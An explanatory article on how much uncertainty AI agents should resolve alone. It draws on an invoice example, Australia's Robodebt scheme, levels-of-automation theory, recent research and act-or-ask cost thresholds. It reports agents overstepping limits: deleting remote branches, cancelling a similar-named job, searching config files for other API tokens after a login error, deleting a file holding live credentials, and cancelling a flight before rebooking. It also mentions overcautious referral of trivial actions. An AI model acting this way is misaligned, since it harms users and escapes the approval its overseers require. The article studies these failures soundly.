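# How much uncertainty an automated system may resolve on its own: delegation boundaries for agentic AI

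## Fixed-rule systems and agents

An automated system runs into open questions, just as a person doing the same work would, such as whether two records describe the same purchase, whether a figure is a mistake, or whether an instruction applies to the current case. The system resolves uncertainty when it picks one answer and acts on it. Its delegation boundary is the line between the questions it settles alone and those it hands to a person.

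For most of the history of business software, programmers decided in advance what a system could settle on its own. They wrote fixed-rule, or deterministic, systems, which follow prewritten rules and so give the same output for the same input. In an AI agent, by contrast, an AI model chooses the steps and tools for reaching a goal and adjusts after each result. The model is usually a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. A tool is any program or service that the agent can call, such as email, a database or a payment system. Because the agent chooses its steps as it goes, it meets questions that its designers never listed, and it settles some of them itself. Every organisation that uses an agent has to decide which of these questions the agent should settle.

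### One invoice, two systems

Suppose a company sends a supplier a purchase order for £5,000 and receives an invoice for £5,400. The company's accounts software follows a fixed rule. It pays any invoice within 2% of the order and queues the rest for a clerk. This invoice is 8% over, so it joins the queue. The software cannot find out why the price differs, but the clerk who opens the case the next morning can phone the buyer, search the inbox or write to the supplier.

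Suppose a manager gives the same invoice to an agent that can use the company's email, order records and payment system, with the instruction "sort out this invoice". The agent searches the inbox and finds a message about an agreed price rise. The message may concern a different order, the person who agreed to the rise may have had no authority to do so, and the rise may have been 5% rather than 8%. The instruction is also loose enough that the agent could satisfy it by paying £5,400, by paying £5,000 and disputing the rest, by amending the order, or by writing a summary for the manager. The agent must choose one of these or stop and ask someone, and nobody has written a rule for making that choice.

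### How fixed rules handle the unknown

The designers of a fixed-rule system make their decisions before the first case arrives, starting with which inputs the system will use. The payment rule uses an order number, an order total and an invoice total. It cannot use anything else the company has on file, including the email. By choosing these inputs, the designers have in effect decided that correspondence never changes what the company pays automatically.

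The designers then set a tolerance, the size of difference that the system ignores. If the order total is P and the invoice total is I, the system pays when |I − P| ≤ 0.02P. An invoice for £5,090 against the £5,000 order might include an expected delivery charge or a typing error, or the supplier might be deliberately overcharging. The system pays in all of these cases because the designers, without finding out which is true, have judged that £90 is too little to justify a clerk's time.

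Fixed-rule systems also need defaults, which determine what happens when an input is missing or an answer fails to arrive. If an invoice has no order number, the software can reject it, hold it, or match it to an order by supplier and date. If a clerk leaves a queued case untouched for a month, the software can keep holding the money, send a reminder, or release the payment. The choice of default can matter a great deal because it supplies an answer where there is no evidence for one.

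Whatever the rules do not cover becomes an exception, a case that the system passes to a person. The £5,400 invoice is one.

An advantage of this arrangement is that anyone with access to the code can read the boundary. A tester can submit invoices for £5,100.00 and £5,100.01, check that the system pays the first and queues the second, and expect the same result next year. The company can also calculate its exposure before it switches the system on. If it places £10 million of orders a year and receives one invoice for each, the system cannot pay more than £200,000 above the order totals, however careless or dishonest the suppliers are.

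The drawback of that certainty is that a clerk has to review every invoice in the queue, including the £5,400 one, which may be in order. Widening the tolerance to 8% would clear that invoice, but it would also clear every unexplained 8% excess from other suppliers and raise the maximum overpayment to £800,000. No tolerance setting can separate legitimate price rises from illegitimate ones, because the software doesn't receive the information needed to distinguish them.

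### Robodebt

A fixed-rule system itself resolves some uncertainty in every case it handles, and if its designers chose a bad answer, it gives that answer every time. Australia's Robodebt scheme applied a bad answer to several hundred thousand people. The government ran it from about July 2015 to November 2019 to recover welfare benefits from people it suspected of under-reporting their wages. A public inquiry under Catherine Holmes reported on the scheme in July 2023 (Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, 2023).

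Australian law based the benefit on a person's actual income each fortnight, but the tax office held only the totals that employers had declared, often for a whole financial year. What each person had earned in a given fortnight was therefore uncertain. The law blog post barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) quotes at length the Commission's overview of how the scheme handled this. The Department of Human Services compared the employer's total with what the recipient had reported and, where the two differed, required the recipient to explain the difference online. If the recipient did not respond, did not account for the difference, or agreed that the total was right, the system divided the total evenly among the fortnights in the period. Wherever the averaged figure exceeded what the person could earn before losing benefit, the system treated the excess benefit as a debt.

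In a hypothetical case, a casual worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and draws benefit for the other 13 fortnights of the year, truthfully reporting no income. The system averages her A$26,000 in earnings over all 26 fortnights and infers A$1,000 of hidden income in each benefit fortnight. It then claims back the amount by which that income would have reduced her benefit.

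Averaging gives the right answer only for people with steady pay, which many people on income support do not have. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), which investigated six people referred by the Royal Commission, restates the finding that assuming equal instalments of income flawed the scheme from the outset. A researcher who wrote an expert report for the inquiry wrote on Austaxpolicy that the assumption suits students particularly badly, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

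Robodebt did ask a person, but it asked the wrong one, and its designers let a default decide the case when no answer came. The department put the question to recipients, who might need payslips up to five years old, although its own website had told them to keep payslips for six months. It sent letters to old addresses, and it deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off its letters to push people online. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of recipients made contact, so the department could have foreseen that the default would decide most cases. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* includes the Commission's inference from the pilot that, at full scale, 60% of the planned interventions would produce debts that were probably inaccurate. The department's own figures show that by 27 January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those the online stage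 had processed, had debts based on averaging.

The department had matched its records against tax data for years before Robodebt, and had sometimes averaged income too, often with the recipient's agreement that the result was accurate. A mismatch used to start a manual review, in which a compliance officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, required payslip details from the employer. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year. From September 2016 the automated system sent 20,000 notices a week. The data and the method of averaging income across fortnights were much the same as before, but the department had moved the delegation boundary so that software now resolved mismatches that officers used to investigate.

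The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion, according to the overview that barnoldlaw reproduces. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the Federal Court judgment that approved a new settlement with A$475 million in compensation, gives slightly higher totals. It states that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of that.

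Robodebt's rules were rigid and, in principle, readable. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Royal Commission's description of software with "no ability to move outside of specific and defined action". In 2014, before the launch, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might not fit the legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next year did not mention averaging. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, examined the business rules and said he was satisfied that they captured the legal requirements. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that an official intentionally misled him during that investigation. A boundary in code is therefore a reliable safeguard only if the people who check it are independent and have the relevant facts.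 The Royal Commission recommended that agencies open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts. The software followed its specification, and responsibility for the scheme lies with the people who chose the default and then defended it.

### The agent's loop and its four parts

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines an agent as an AI model that directs its own processes and tool use and decides for itself how to achieve what the user wants. The agent plans a step, acts, observes the result and adjusts the plan, repeating this loop until it finishes the task or needs a person. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, describes the same cycle and applies the term "agent" only to systems that follow it. The framework uses "plans" to mean that an agent produces output we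 would associate with planning if it came from a human, without implying understanding or intent.

In the invoice example, the agent might start the loop by querying the order records, which return a figure of £5,000. The £400 gap then becomes part of the model's input for choosing the next step, a search of the inbox. The search finds the email, which in turn influences the step after that. If the search had found nothing, the agent would have looked elsewhere. Because each step depends on the results of earlier ones, agents can adapt to what they find, but a misreading near the start can also make every later step wrong.

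Anthropic divides an agent into four parts. The model supplies the reasoning. The harness consists of the instructions and guardrails that the model works under; the company's example is an instruction never to submit expenses without the user's confirmation. The tools are the services that the model can use. The environment is the place where the agent runs, with the files, websites and systems it can reach there. (Usage varies: for Reid and colleagues the harness is the software that runs the loop and turns the model's output into actions, while a separate "scaffold" connects the model to its tools.)

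All four parts affect what happens to the £5,400 invoice. A better model may notice that the email names no order number. The harness can include an instruction to stop before any payment above the order total. If the payment system is not among the tools, the agent can recommend paying but cannot pay. If the environment includes only one employee's inbox, the agent may miss a second email, in a colleague's inbox, withdrawing the price rise. An organisation can therefore move the boundary by changing the harness, tools or environment, as well as by improving the model.

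Anthropic illustrates the loop with an expense claim. A user asks Claude to submit the receipts from a business trip, and the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. Claude might notice that it does not know the cap or what other rules apply, and might ask whether to fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive before trying again. This is a vendor's idealised example of its own product, and it is not evidence of how often agents behave this well. It does show that every agent has to distinguish gaps it can fill by looking things up from gaps about preferences or intentions that only the user can fill. Anthropic counts teaching a model to make this distinction among the harder unsolved problems in building agents.

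### What changes when an agent does the work

Reid and colleagues point out that chess engines, self-driving cars and rule-based automation have loops too, so the loop alone does not set agents apart from older software. The differences that matter for the delegation boundary are that an agent interprets language, selects tools, and plans steps nobody listed beforehand.

The payment rule checks whether two numbers are within 2% of each other, which always has a definite answer. The agent works from the phrase "sort out" and an email written for someone else. Ordinary language leaves things unstated, so the agent has to fill them in. If it takes "the new prices" to include this order, it has resolved a question about a contract, and that decision doesn't appear in any line of code.

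In fixed-rule software, the programmer specifies when the payment service is called, which here is only after the 2% test is passed. The agent has access to email, order records and payments at the same time and chooses which to use. That choice alone can decide the outcome. Messaging the supplier leaves every question open, while making a payment settles them all, and the money may be slow or impossible to recover.

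Planning is the hardest of the three to contain. Nobody told the agent to search the inbox, though on this occasion doing so was sensible. But the agent might also decide that the order is out of date and amend it to £5,400. The invoice would then match the order exactly, so it would pass the old 2% rule and be paid without a clerk seeing it. Each step could be within the agent's permissions, but together they defeat the company's control, because whoever wrote the rule assumed that only people change purchase orders.

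An agent's boundary is therefore partly set at run time. The organisation fixes some of it in advance through the tools it grants, the instructions it writes and the approvals it requires. Within those limits, whether the agent identifies a question depends on how the model interprets the situation. An agent that treats the email as proof of the new price identifies no uncertainty to hand over, so an instruction such as "ask if you are unsure" does not help.

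Agents also have to be tested differently. A tester can find the £5,100 figure in the payment rule by reading the code, but cannot find the point at which the agent stops relying on an email that way. The tester has to run many cases and count the outcomes, and the counts may not hold for the next batch. Reid and colleagues note that language models fabricate answers, lose track of long tasks, misstate their confidence, and react to small changes in the wording of a prompt. They therefore distinguish capability, whether an agent can do a task under given conditions, from reliability, whether it does the task consistently over repeated trials. An agent that handles the £5,400 invoice well in a demonstration has shown only capability.

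Some tasks need no agent, but many practical designs combine the two kinds of system. Salesforce's *Not All AI Agent Use Cases Are Created Equal*, a blog post from a company that sells such combinations, places software behaviour on a spectrum from rule-driven to open-ended. It describes a customer-support agent that works out in conversation what the customer needs, then triggers a fixed workflow to file the case. Similarly, the accounts department could let the agent collect the emails and draft an explanation while a fixed rule, which the agent cannot alter, controls the payment. The company could then calculate a ceiling on its losses again, provided that the agent cannot rewrite the purchase order either.

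### Levels of automation

Engineers were classifying ways to divide work between people and machines long before language models existed. The best-known scheme is from *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, which Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000. It splits a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. The decision stage has a scale of ten levels. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 4 the computer suggests one course of action, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

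The scheme describes how much of a task a machine does at each stage, which is more precise than calling the whole process "automated" or "manual". The 2% rule gathers very little information and analyses it with one subtraction, yet for invoices inside the tolerance it decides and pays with nobody involved. An agent that searches the inbox, compares documents and then waits for a manager's approval is far more automated than the rule in the first two stages and less automated in the last two. The three researchers included the reliability of the automation and the consequences of its errors among the criteria for choosing a level.

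The scheme does not specify which open questions the system may settle. This omission did little harm in the settings it was designed for, such as aircraft cockpits and air traffic control. The designer of a collision warning, for example, knows in advance what the device must detect. But an agent told to "sort out this invoice" faces an unknown number of questions, which emerge only as the work proceeds.

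Two agents at level 5 could each propose to pay £5,400 and wait for the manager's approval. The first accepts the email as proof and tells the manager that the invoice matches the agreed price. The second attaches the email and notes that the sender's authority to agree a price rise is unconfirmed. The ten-level scale doesn't distinguish between them, although the first agent has already settled the question that the manager was supposed to decide.

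## The kinds of uncertainty an agent meets

An organisation has to sort an agent's open questions before deciding which to delegate. A practical way is to group them by what would settle each one, such as more thought, a document, a trial run or somebody's decision.

Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, identify four questions an agent needs to answer before acting: what the person is asking for, what evidence it may rely on, what method it may use, and who has the authority to decide. Whatever remains unsettled about one of these questions is a closure gap, measured as the probability that the answer is not yet clear enough to act on. An evidence gap of 0.3, for example, means a 30% chance that the evidence is inadequate. Designers can't observe this probability directly, so they have to estimate it from symptoms such as conflicting citations, repeated questions or refused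 permissions.

The framework is conceptual and untested. Both authors are executives at Taller Technologies, a software company, and they present their claims about what the gaps predict as hypotheses for others to test.

Armesto and Kolb treat risk as a measure of severity, not as a further gap. Higher risk raises the certainty an agent needs before it acts, so reformatting a document requires little certainty and giving a medical recommendation requires a great deal. This works only if the agent knows what its action will do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes safety checks on its coding agent, lists as one cause of dangerous actions an agent's mistaken belief that a shared resource is for testing. An agent with that belief underestimates the severity of its action and then requires too little certainty about everything else. It therefore makes sense to treat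 effects as a fifth kind of uncertainty, covering what an action will change and whether anyone can undo it. The survey *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025) also lists the outcomes of actions as an object of uncertainty, along with instructions and planning.

| Kind | Open question | Telltale sign | Right next move | Failure if skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | What is the person asking for? | Several different actions would satisfy the request | Ask | Solving the wrong problem |
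| Evidence | On what grounds? | Old, conflicting or untraceable sources | Look it up, compare sources, reject unsuitable ones | A fluent argument from bad grounds |
| Procedure | By what method? | Repeated retries, an unsuitable tool, no way back | Simulate, or use the approved route | A sound result by an unsafe or unauditable method |
| Authority | Who may decide? | A missing approval, or an action outside the agent's role | Escalate, or abstain | A correct answer but an unauthorised decision |
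| Effects | What will change, and can anyone undo it? | The agent cannot say who else depends on the thing it will alter | Simulate, check ownership, or take a reversible step first | Unexpected and perhaps permanent damage |

Sometimes none of these gaps exists, and the agent has a poor answer to a clear question. For example, if a programmer has agreed on which tests a piece of code must pass and the code fails them, the agent should think longer and try again.

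### The five kinds in the invoice

The request "Sort out this invoice" is ambiguous, so the agent should name the possible actions and ask which one the manager wants. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose a narrower test that software can apply without relying on the model's judgement. Under their test, a request has a "specification gap" when the tool the agent is about to use requires information that nobody has supplied. For example, "give Sarah a bonus" doesn't specify which Sarah, how much or why, and a payroll tool requires those details. This test can miss the ambiguity in the invoice request. A payment tool might require a supplier, an account and an amount, and the agent could copy all three from the invoice without learning whether the manager wanted to pay it.

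The email raises questions of evidence. If the agreed rise was 5%, for instance, the correct price is £5,250. The agent can look for a revised price list, an amendment to the order or a later message withdrawing the offer. It also has to consider whether the company accepts an email as proof of a price. Armesto and Kolb particularly stress this point because an organisation's rules can exclude an accurate document.

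Even if the records confirm the new price, the agent still has to choose how to correct the mismatch. Letting the agent amend the order would defeat the 2% rule, so the approved procedure might require the buyer to amend it instead. The supplier receives the same sum either way, but only the approved procedure leaves a record that an auditor can accept.

Authority concerns who may commit the company to another £400. The agent may be able to find that person's name in the approval rules. It should then prepare the payment, state the amount and the reason for the increase, and ask that person to approve or refuse it. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that the organisation's policy should specify, for each tool, which actions need such approval. A model that judges from the wording of a request can misjudge what is sensitive, and someone can manipulate it into treating a risky action as routine.

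Paying the £5,400 may have other effects, such as closing the order in the company's records or setting the higher price for the next order. An agent that doesn't know can save the payment as a draft and check what would change. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of agents acting without checking first. A user asked an agent to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. Leading models cancelled the flight, then discovered that no suitable seat existed, which left the traveller with no flight. An agent can also remain uncertain about the effects after it acts. If the payment system returns an unclear response, the agent does not know whether the money has gone, and trying again could pay the supplier twice.

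### What research can settle and what only a person can settle

The most important distinction among these questions is whether the agent can answer them by research or needs a person. The price on an amended order exists whether or not the agent finds it. But the manager may not have a preference between paying and disputing until they think about it, and the agent does not have permission until someone gives it.

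A more capable model will find facts faster and may predict the manager's choice very accurately, but it still needs her actual approval. She can refuse, and until she decides, nobody with authority has accepted responsibility for the extra £400, however long the model reasons. Armesto and Kolb describe long reasoning in such cases as "fluent work over an undercompiled problem", meaning that the agent is working hard on a question whose terms nobody has settled.

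Organisations can turn some questions of authority into questions of fact by writing down permission in advance. If company policy lets buyers accept increases of up to 10%, the agent can look up the policy and the sender's role. Armesto and Kolb call the range of actions approved this way a delegation envelope. A manager can do the same for preferences by leaving a standing instruction to dispute every unexplained increase. Someone still has to decide on each policy or instruction, but only once.

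Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, examined 19,022 steps at which agents faced uncertainty in τ-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated retail and airline customers. In 89.1% of these steps, the answer was in profiles, tools, policies, calculations or the earlier conversation. The other 10.9% depended on an intention or preference that the customer had to supply. The largest group, 6,438 steps, involved identifying the right customer, booking or item. In another 645 steps, the agent asked the customer for something it could have looked up.

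These proportions describe routine customer service, where the rules are already written down. For example, when an agent was unsure whether an airline's policy allowed a change, Li and colleagues counted that as something the agent could look up. In an accounts department with unwritten approval habits, fewer answers would be on file. The count also weights every step equally, so a wrong guess about what a customer wants counts the same as an unchecked order number.

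To tell the two sources apart automatically, Li and colleagues have a model propose five readings of the user's goal and estimate, under each reading, how likely each next action is. They measure uncertainty by entropy, H, which is zero when one action is certain and grows as the probabilities spread over more actions. If p₁ to p₅ are the probabilities under the five readings and p̄ is their average, then

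H(p̄) = [H(p̄) − average of H(pₖ)] + average of H(pₖ).

The bracketed term measures disagreement between readings, and the last term measures the doubt left within a reading. Suppose the manager's instruction has only two readings. If the agent would certainly pay under one and certainly dispute under the other, all the entropy comes from disagreement, so the agent should ask the manager. If both readings leave the agent evenly split between paying £5,400 and paying £5,250, all the entropy comes from doubt within the readings, so the agent should check the records. When disagreement is high, the agent asks first, because the right thing to look up can depend on what the user meant.

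In tests with a small model, Qwen3-8B, the base agent completed 17.4% of tasks on average. A version that could only ask the user completed 25.2%, one that could only check facts completed 22.9%, and the full method completed 28.2%. Fact-checking alone raised the success rate on airline tasks from 18% to 30% but lowered it slightly on retail tasks, from 16.8% to 15.7%, so the value of each source of information depended on the type of task. All the success rates are low, and the airline test had only 50 tasks.

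The formula has no term for authority. An agent can be certain that the manager wants the invoice paid and certain that £5,400 is the agreed price. Both terms are then zero, so under this method the agent acts, even if neither it nor the manager is allowed to approve the payment. An organisation needs a separate check for permission, however well the agent measures its other uncertainties.

### Three cases from an incident log

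Anthropic uses several cases adapted from its internal log of agent misbehaviour to illustrate what a classifier that reviews its coding agent's actions should block. In three of them, the agent resolved an uncertainty on its own when it should not have.

In one case, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a program's code, stored on the programmer's own machine (local) or on a server that colleagues share (remote). The agent listed the remote branches, selected some with a search pattern, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only local branches, so the agent had resolved an ambiguity on its own. It could learn from the code's history how long each branch had been idle, but not which ones the user wanted to delete. Because the deletion was irreversible, the agent should have been more certain of what the user meant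 than it would need to be for a reversible change.

Another user said "cancel my job", referring to a program running on a cluster of shared computers. The agent queried the cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. It lacked evidence that this was the right job and wrongly treated the similar name as proof. Checking who had submitted the job might have settled the matter. If the user had two jobs running, however, the records could not show which one to cancel, and the agent would have had to ask. The job could also have belonged to somebody else, in which case the user had no authority to cancel it either.

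In the remaining case, the agent hit a login error partway through a task and started searching settings and configuration files for other API tokens, which are keys that let software into a service. It treated a question of authority, whether it should have access, as a question of procedure, how to get in. A working token shows only that the service accepts it, and the owner may have issued it for a different task. The equivalent in the accounts department would be an agent that reaches its payment limit, finds a director's password in a shared folder and uses it to pay the £5,400.

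The search for tokens also shows that the advice to look things up before asking has an exception, because an agent needs permission to look through sensitive material. Reading a price list does no harm, but searching for other people's credentials exceeds what the user asked for, even if the agent never uses them.

Anthropic's classifier treats anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so "clean up my branches" does not authorise a mass deletion, even though deleting branches is clearly related to the request. The cases are the company's own short summaries and do not show how often its agents behave this way.

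### Misclosure

Armesto and Kolb call an output a misclosure when it would pass a reasonable check of its quality, but nobody can properly approve it or the system wrongly carries it out. The problem must come from a requirement of meaning, evidence, procedure or authority that was missing, misread or broken. The term covers both a correct answer drawn from an out-of-date policy and an action taken without permission.

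Suppose the agent pays the right price, £5,400, on the word of a buyer who had no power to accept an increase. This is misclosure, because the payment is unauthorised. If the agent had permission to pay the agreed price but miscalculated it as £5,450, the error would be what Armesto and Kolb call undersearch, and more careful work would fix it. An agent can also be too cautious, referring a trivial, reversible action to a manager when policy already allows it.

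Tests that score only the finished task miss misclosure. In *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), Qu, Zhang and colleagues gave four coding agents a casual request to tidy a folder of five files. Two files were rubbish, two belonged to the project, and the fifth looked like an old backup but held the only copy of the login details for a live system. Three agents deleted the fifth file. They had also removed the rubbish, so a test of task completion could have recorded a success.

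Qu and colleagues also ran pairs of scenarios that differed only in whether the prompt stated what the agent was allowed to touch. Anthropic's agent Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt included this statement, but did so in 17.1% of runs when it was missing. The agent's ability was the same in both conditions, so the missing statement must account for the difference. This supports treating authority separately from competence, although an agent that follows written boundaries may still be unable to infer unwritten ones. *SNARE* (2026), which builds on this work, reports unauthorised extra actions in 19.51% of harmless tasks across four agent products and five models. Its scenarios are designed to bring out such behaviour, so the figure is not an estimate for everyday use.

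To test for misclosure directly, Armesto and Kolb propose changing one requirement at a time in an otherwise plausible task, for instance by replacing the current travel policy with an old one. Researchers would then compare giving the model more time to think with supplying the missing requirement. If the failures persist with more thinking time but stop once the requirement is supplied, misclosure is a distinct problem with its own remedy. Qu and colleagues ran only part of this test. They supplied permission but did not check whether more thinking would have worked as well.

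### Where the categories blur

Other researchers have arrived at similar divisions. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, of Brown University, distinguish gaps in specification, verification and authority. Their verification category includes both unconfirmed facts and actions whose success the agent cannot confirm, so it covers the evidence category used here and part of the effects category. The overlap suggests that the distinctions are useful to designers, but it does not show that five is the right number of categories or that the boundaries between them are in the right places.

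Some evidence suggests that the kind of problem affects how well agents cope. Liu and colleagues tested 17 models on 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks, one that the agent should complete and one that it should decline or query. On average, models handled both versions correctly in 67% of pairs where the obstacle was a missing tool, but in only 28% where sources conflicted. Whether the problem was visible at the start or emerged during the work made no detectable difference. An organisation that checks its agent only on tasks with missing tools would therefore overestimate how well it handles the two price figures in the invoice case.

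The same tests support treating effects as a separate kind of uncertainty. Liu and colleagues looked at only the pairs in which a model had completed the proper task. In those pairs, models correctly held back on the other version 57.2% of the time if the task changed something, such as sending an email, and 58.6% if it only required a report. The models were no more careful when a task would change something. The study's categories do not match the five kinds exactly, and each task was run only once per model.

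A single question can also involve more than one kind of uncertainty. Whether "the new prices" in the email include this order is a question about meaning, but the agent would look for the answer in documents. Whether the buyer could accept the increase is a factual question about authority. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) uses a separate label for questions that are both ambiguous and beyond the model's knowledge. Clarifying the question reduced uncertainty most when the problem was ambiguity, but it also reduced uncertainty when the problem was missing knowledge, by more than a fifth in several comparisons. A fall in uncertainty after a clarification is therefore weak evidence that the question was ambiguous.

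A confidence score does not identify the source of the uncertainty either. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, point out that the score may concern the answer itself, the information needed to proceed, or the system's operating conditions. They imagine an employee asking whether she can approve a laptop purchase for a contractor under the travel budget. The system finds rules about employees and almost nothing about contractors. A score of 60% on its draft answer would not show whether the system misread the rules, the search missed a document, or the company has never decided the point, and each of these calls for a different next step.

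Models often misidentify the source of their uncertainty when they have to name it. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (2025) found that they tend to call a question ambiguous and seldom admit that they lack the ability to answer it. Li and colleagues tested a small model on 240 airline steps, where it had to choose between acting, asking and checking. With prompting alone, the model scored 54% on macro-F1, which averages performance over the three choices and counts both wrong picks and missed cases. With their calibrated method, the same model scored 74%, so it still made many wrong choices.

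In the invoice case, an agent that mistakes the authority question for an evidence question will keep searching the inbox. It may find two more messages that mention the new price, and each will make the payment look better supported, although nobody with the power to approve it wrote either one. Searching may also make the agent less likely to ask. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models given retrieved text were less likely to ask a clarifying question, whether or not the original question was ambiguous. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian would limit the agent in advance to one defined check, after which it hands the case to a person if the answer is still missing.

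## When acting costs less than asking

Asking a person takes their time, and an agent that hands over every open question saves nobody any work. An agent must still hand over decisions it has no authority to make. But when it has that authority and is only unsure of the answer, whether it should act or ask depends on how the expected harm from a wrong answer compares with the time asking would take.

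### The basic rule

Suppose the agent would be right with probability p, a wrong action would cost the company L, and asking costs c. Acting goes wrong with probability 1 − p, so its average cost is (1 − p)L. Asking costs c every time. The agent should act when

(1 − p)L < c, which rearranges to p > 1 − c/L.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) applies this rule to language-model agents and proves that no other threshold gives a lower expected cost if p is accurate.

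Suppose the cost of asking, c, is £5, roughly ten minutes of a clerk's time. If the agent pays the £5,400 invoice and the price rise turns out to be invalid, the company loses £400. The agent therefore needs to be more than 98.75% sure before it pays, since 1 − 5/400 = 0.9875. At 95% confidence, the expected loss is £20, four times the cost of asking. If only £10 were in dispute, the agent would need to be just 50% sure, and if less than £5 were in dispute, asking would cost more than the company could lose by paying.

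The threshold depends on the ratio of c to L, so it varies from one decision to the next, even for the same agent. A company that tells its agent to ask whenever its confidence falls below 90% will get too many questions about small sums and too few about large ones.

### A reviewer who misses things

So far the person who answers has always put a mistake right. Suppose instead that the person corrects a wrong action with probability h. Asking then costs c plus the average cost of the mistakes that slip through, and the agent should act when

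(1 − p)L < c + (1 − p)(1 − h)L, which rearranges to p > 1 − c/(hL).

With h = 0.5, the threshold for the £400 error falls to 97.5%. For the £10 error, a review costs £5 and saves at most £5 on average, so asking never saves money overall.

| Cost of an error | Act above this confidence if the reviewer catches every error | Act above this confidence if the reviewer catches half |
|---|---|---|
| £10 | 50% | Always act |
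| £40 | 87.5% | 75% |
| £400 | 98.75% | 97.5% |
| £4,000 | 99.875% | 99.75% |

A weaker reviewer gives the agent more freedom because asking becomes less useful, even though the agent is no safer. If the agent is 90% sure about the £400, acting costs £40 on average and asking costs £25, of which £20 comes from errors that the reviewer misses. Only a better agent or a better reviewer can reduce that £20, so an organisation that measures a low h has a problem with its checking as well as a reason to ask less.

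The formula also assumes that the reviewer never overturns a correct action. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) analyses a case where this assumption fails. A small "junior" model can pass its work to a larger "senior" model, which answers afresh and is right with probability q, whether or not the junior was right. If escalating costs γ and a wrong answer costs L, the junior should keep a finished answer when its confidence exceeds q − γ/L. With q = 0.9, γ = £5 and L = £400, that threshold is 88.75%. With a reviewer who catches 90% of errors and never overturns a correct answer, it would be 98.6%. The threshold is about ten points lower for the senior model because that model can replace a correct answer with a wrong one. A manager who looks for flaws in the agent's evidence is closer to the reviewer who never overturns a correct answer, while one who ignores the evidence and decides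 from memory is closer to the senior model.

The rule also assumes that every error has the same cost and that c is constant, although a person who has already answered forty questions that morning will answer the next one less carefully. It further assumes that the answer comes in time and that the same party bears both costs. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju acknowledge that real error and review costs may be uncertain or vary with context, and they tested only yes-or-no decisions.

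### Chow and Horvitz

The rule is much older than language models. C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) concerns pattern-recognition systems, such as machines that read handwritten characters. Such a machine can leave a character to a clerk instead of classifying it, which engineers call the reject option. Chow described the best rule for using this option and showed how the error rate and rejection rate depend on each other.

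*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) restates Chow's rule for a choice between two labels. If an error costs 1 and a rejection costs c, the system picks a label only when the label's probability exceeds 1 − c. With c = 0.2, it answers "yes" above 80%, answers "no" below 20%, and rejects everything between. In the invoice case, dividing the £5 by the £400 gives c = 0.0125 and the same 98.75% threshold. A system does not need an exact probability to follow the rule, because 88% and 96% lead to the same decision when the threshold is 80%. The cost of rejection can also vary from case to case, as in the version of the rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). In the accounts department, for example, a question costs more when the only person who can answer it is on holiday.

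Eric Horvitz applied the same reasoning to software assistants in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His test system at Microsoft, LookOut, read incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It could open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask the user, or do nothing.

Horvitz wrote G for the user having the goal and A for the system acting, and gave each of the four combinations a utility, a measure of how good the outcome is for the user. For example, u(A,¬G) is the utility of acting when the user did not want it. The system should act when the expected utility of acting exceeds that of not acting. The two are equal at a threshold probability p*, and solving for it gives

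p* = [u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] / {[u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] + [u(A,G) − u(¬A,G)]}.

The first bracket is the harm of an unwanted action, and the last is the benefit of a wanted one. Suppose an unwanted action scores 0.2 and leaving the user alone in that case scores 0.8, so the harm is 0.6. If a wanted action scores 1 and failing to help scores 0.4, the benefit is also 0.6, and p* is 50%.

Asking, which Horvitz called dialog, is a third option, and it replaces the single threshold p* with two. If a question scores 0.85 when the user has the goal and 0.65 when the user does not, the system should do nothing when the probability that the user has the goal is below 25%, ask when it is between 25% and 75%, and act when it is above 75%. The simple rule is a special case of the upper threshold. If a correct action scores 0, a wrong one −L and a question −c, the system should switch from asking to acting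 at a probability of 1 − c/L.

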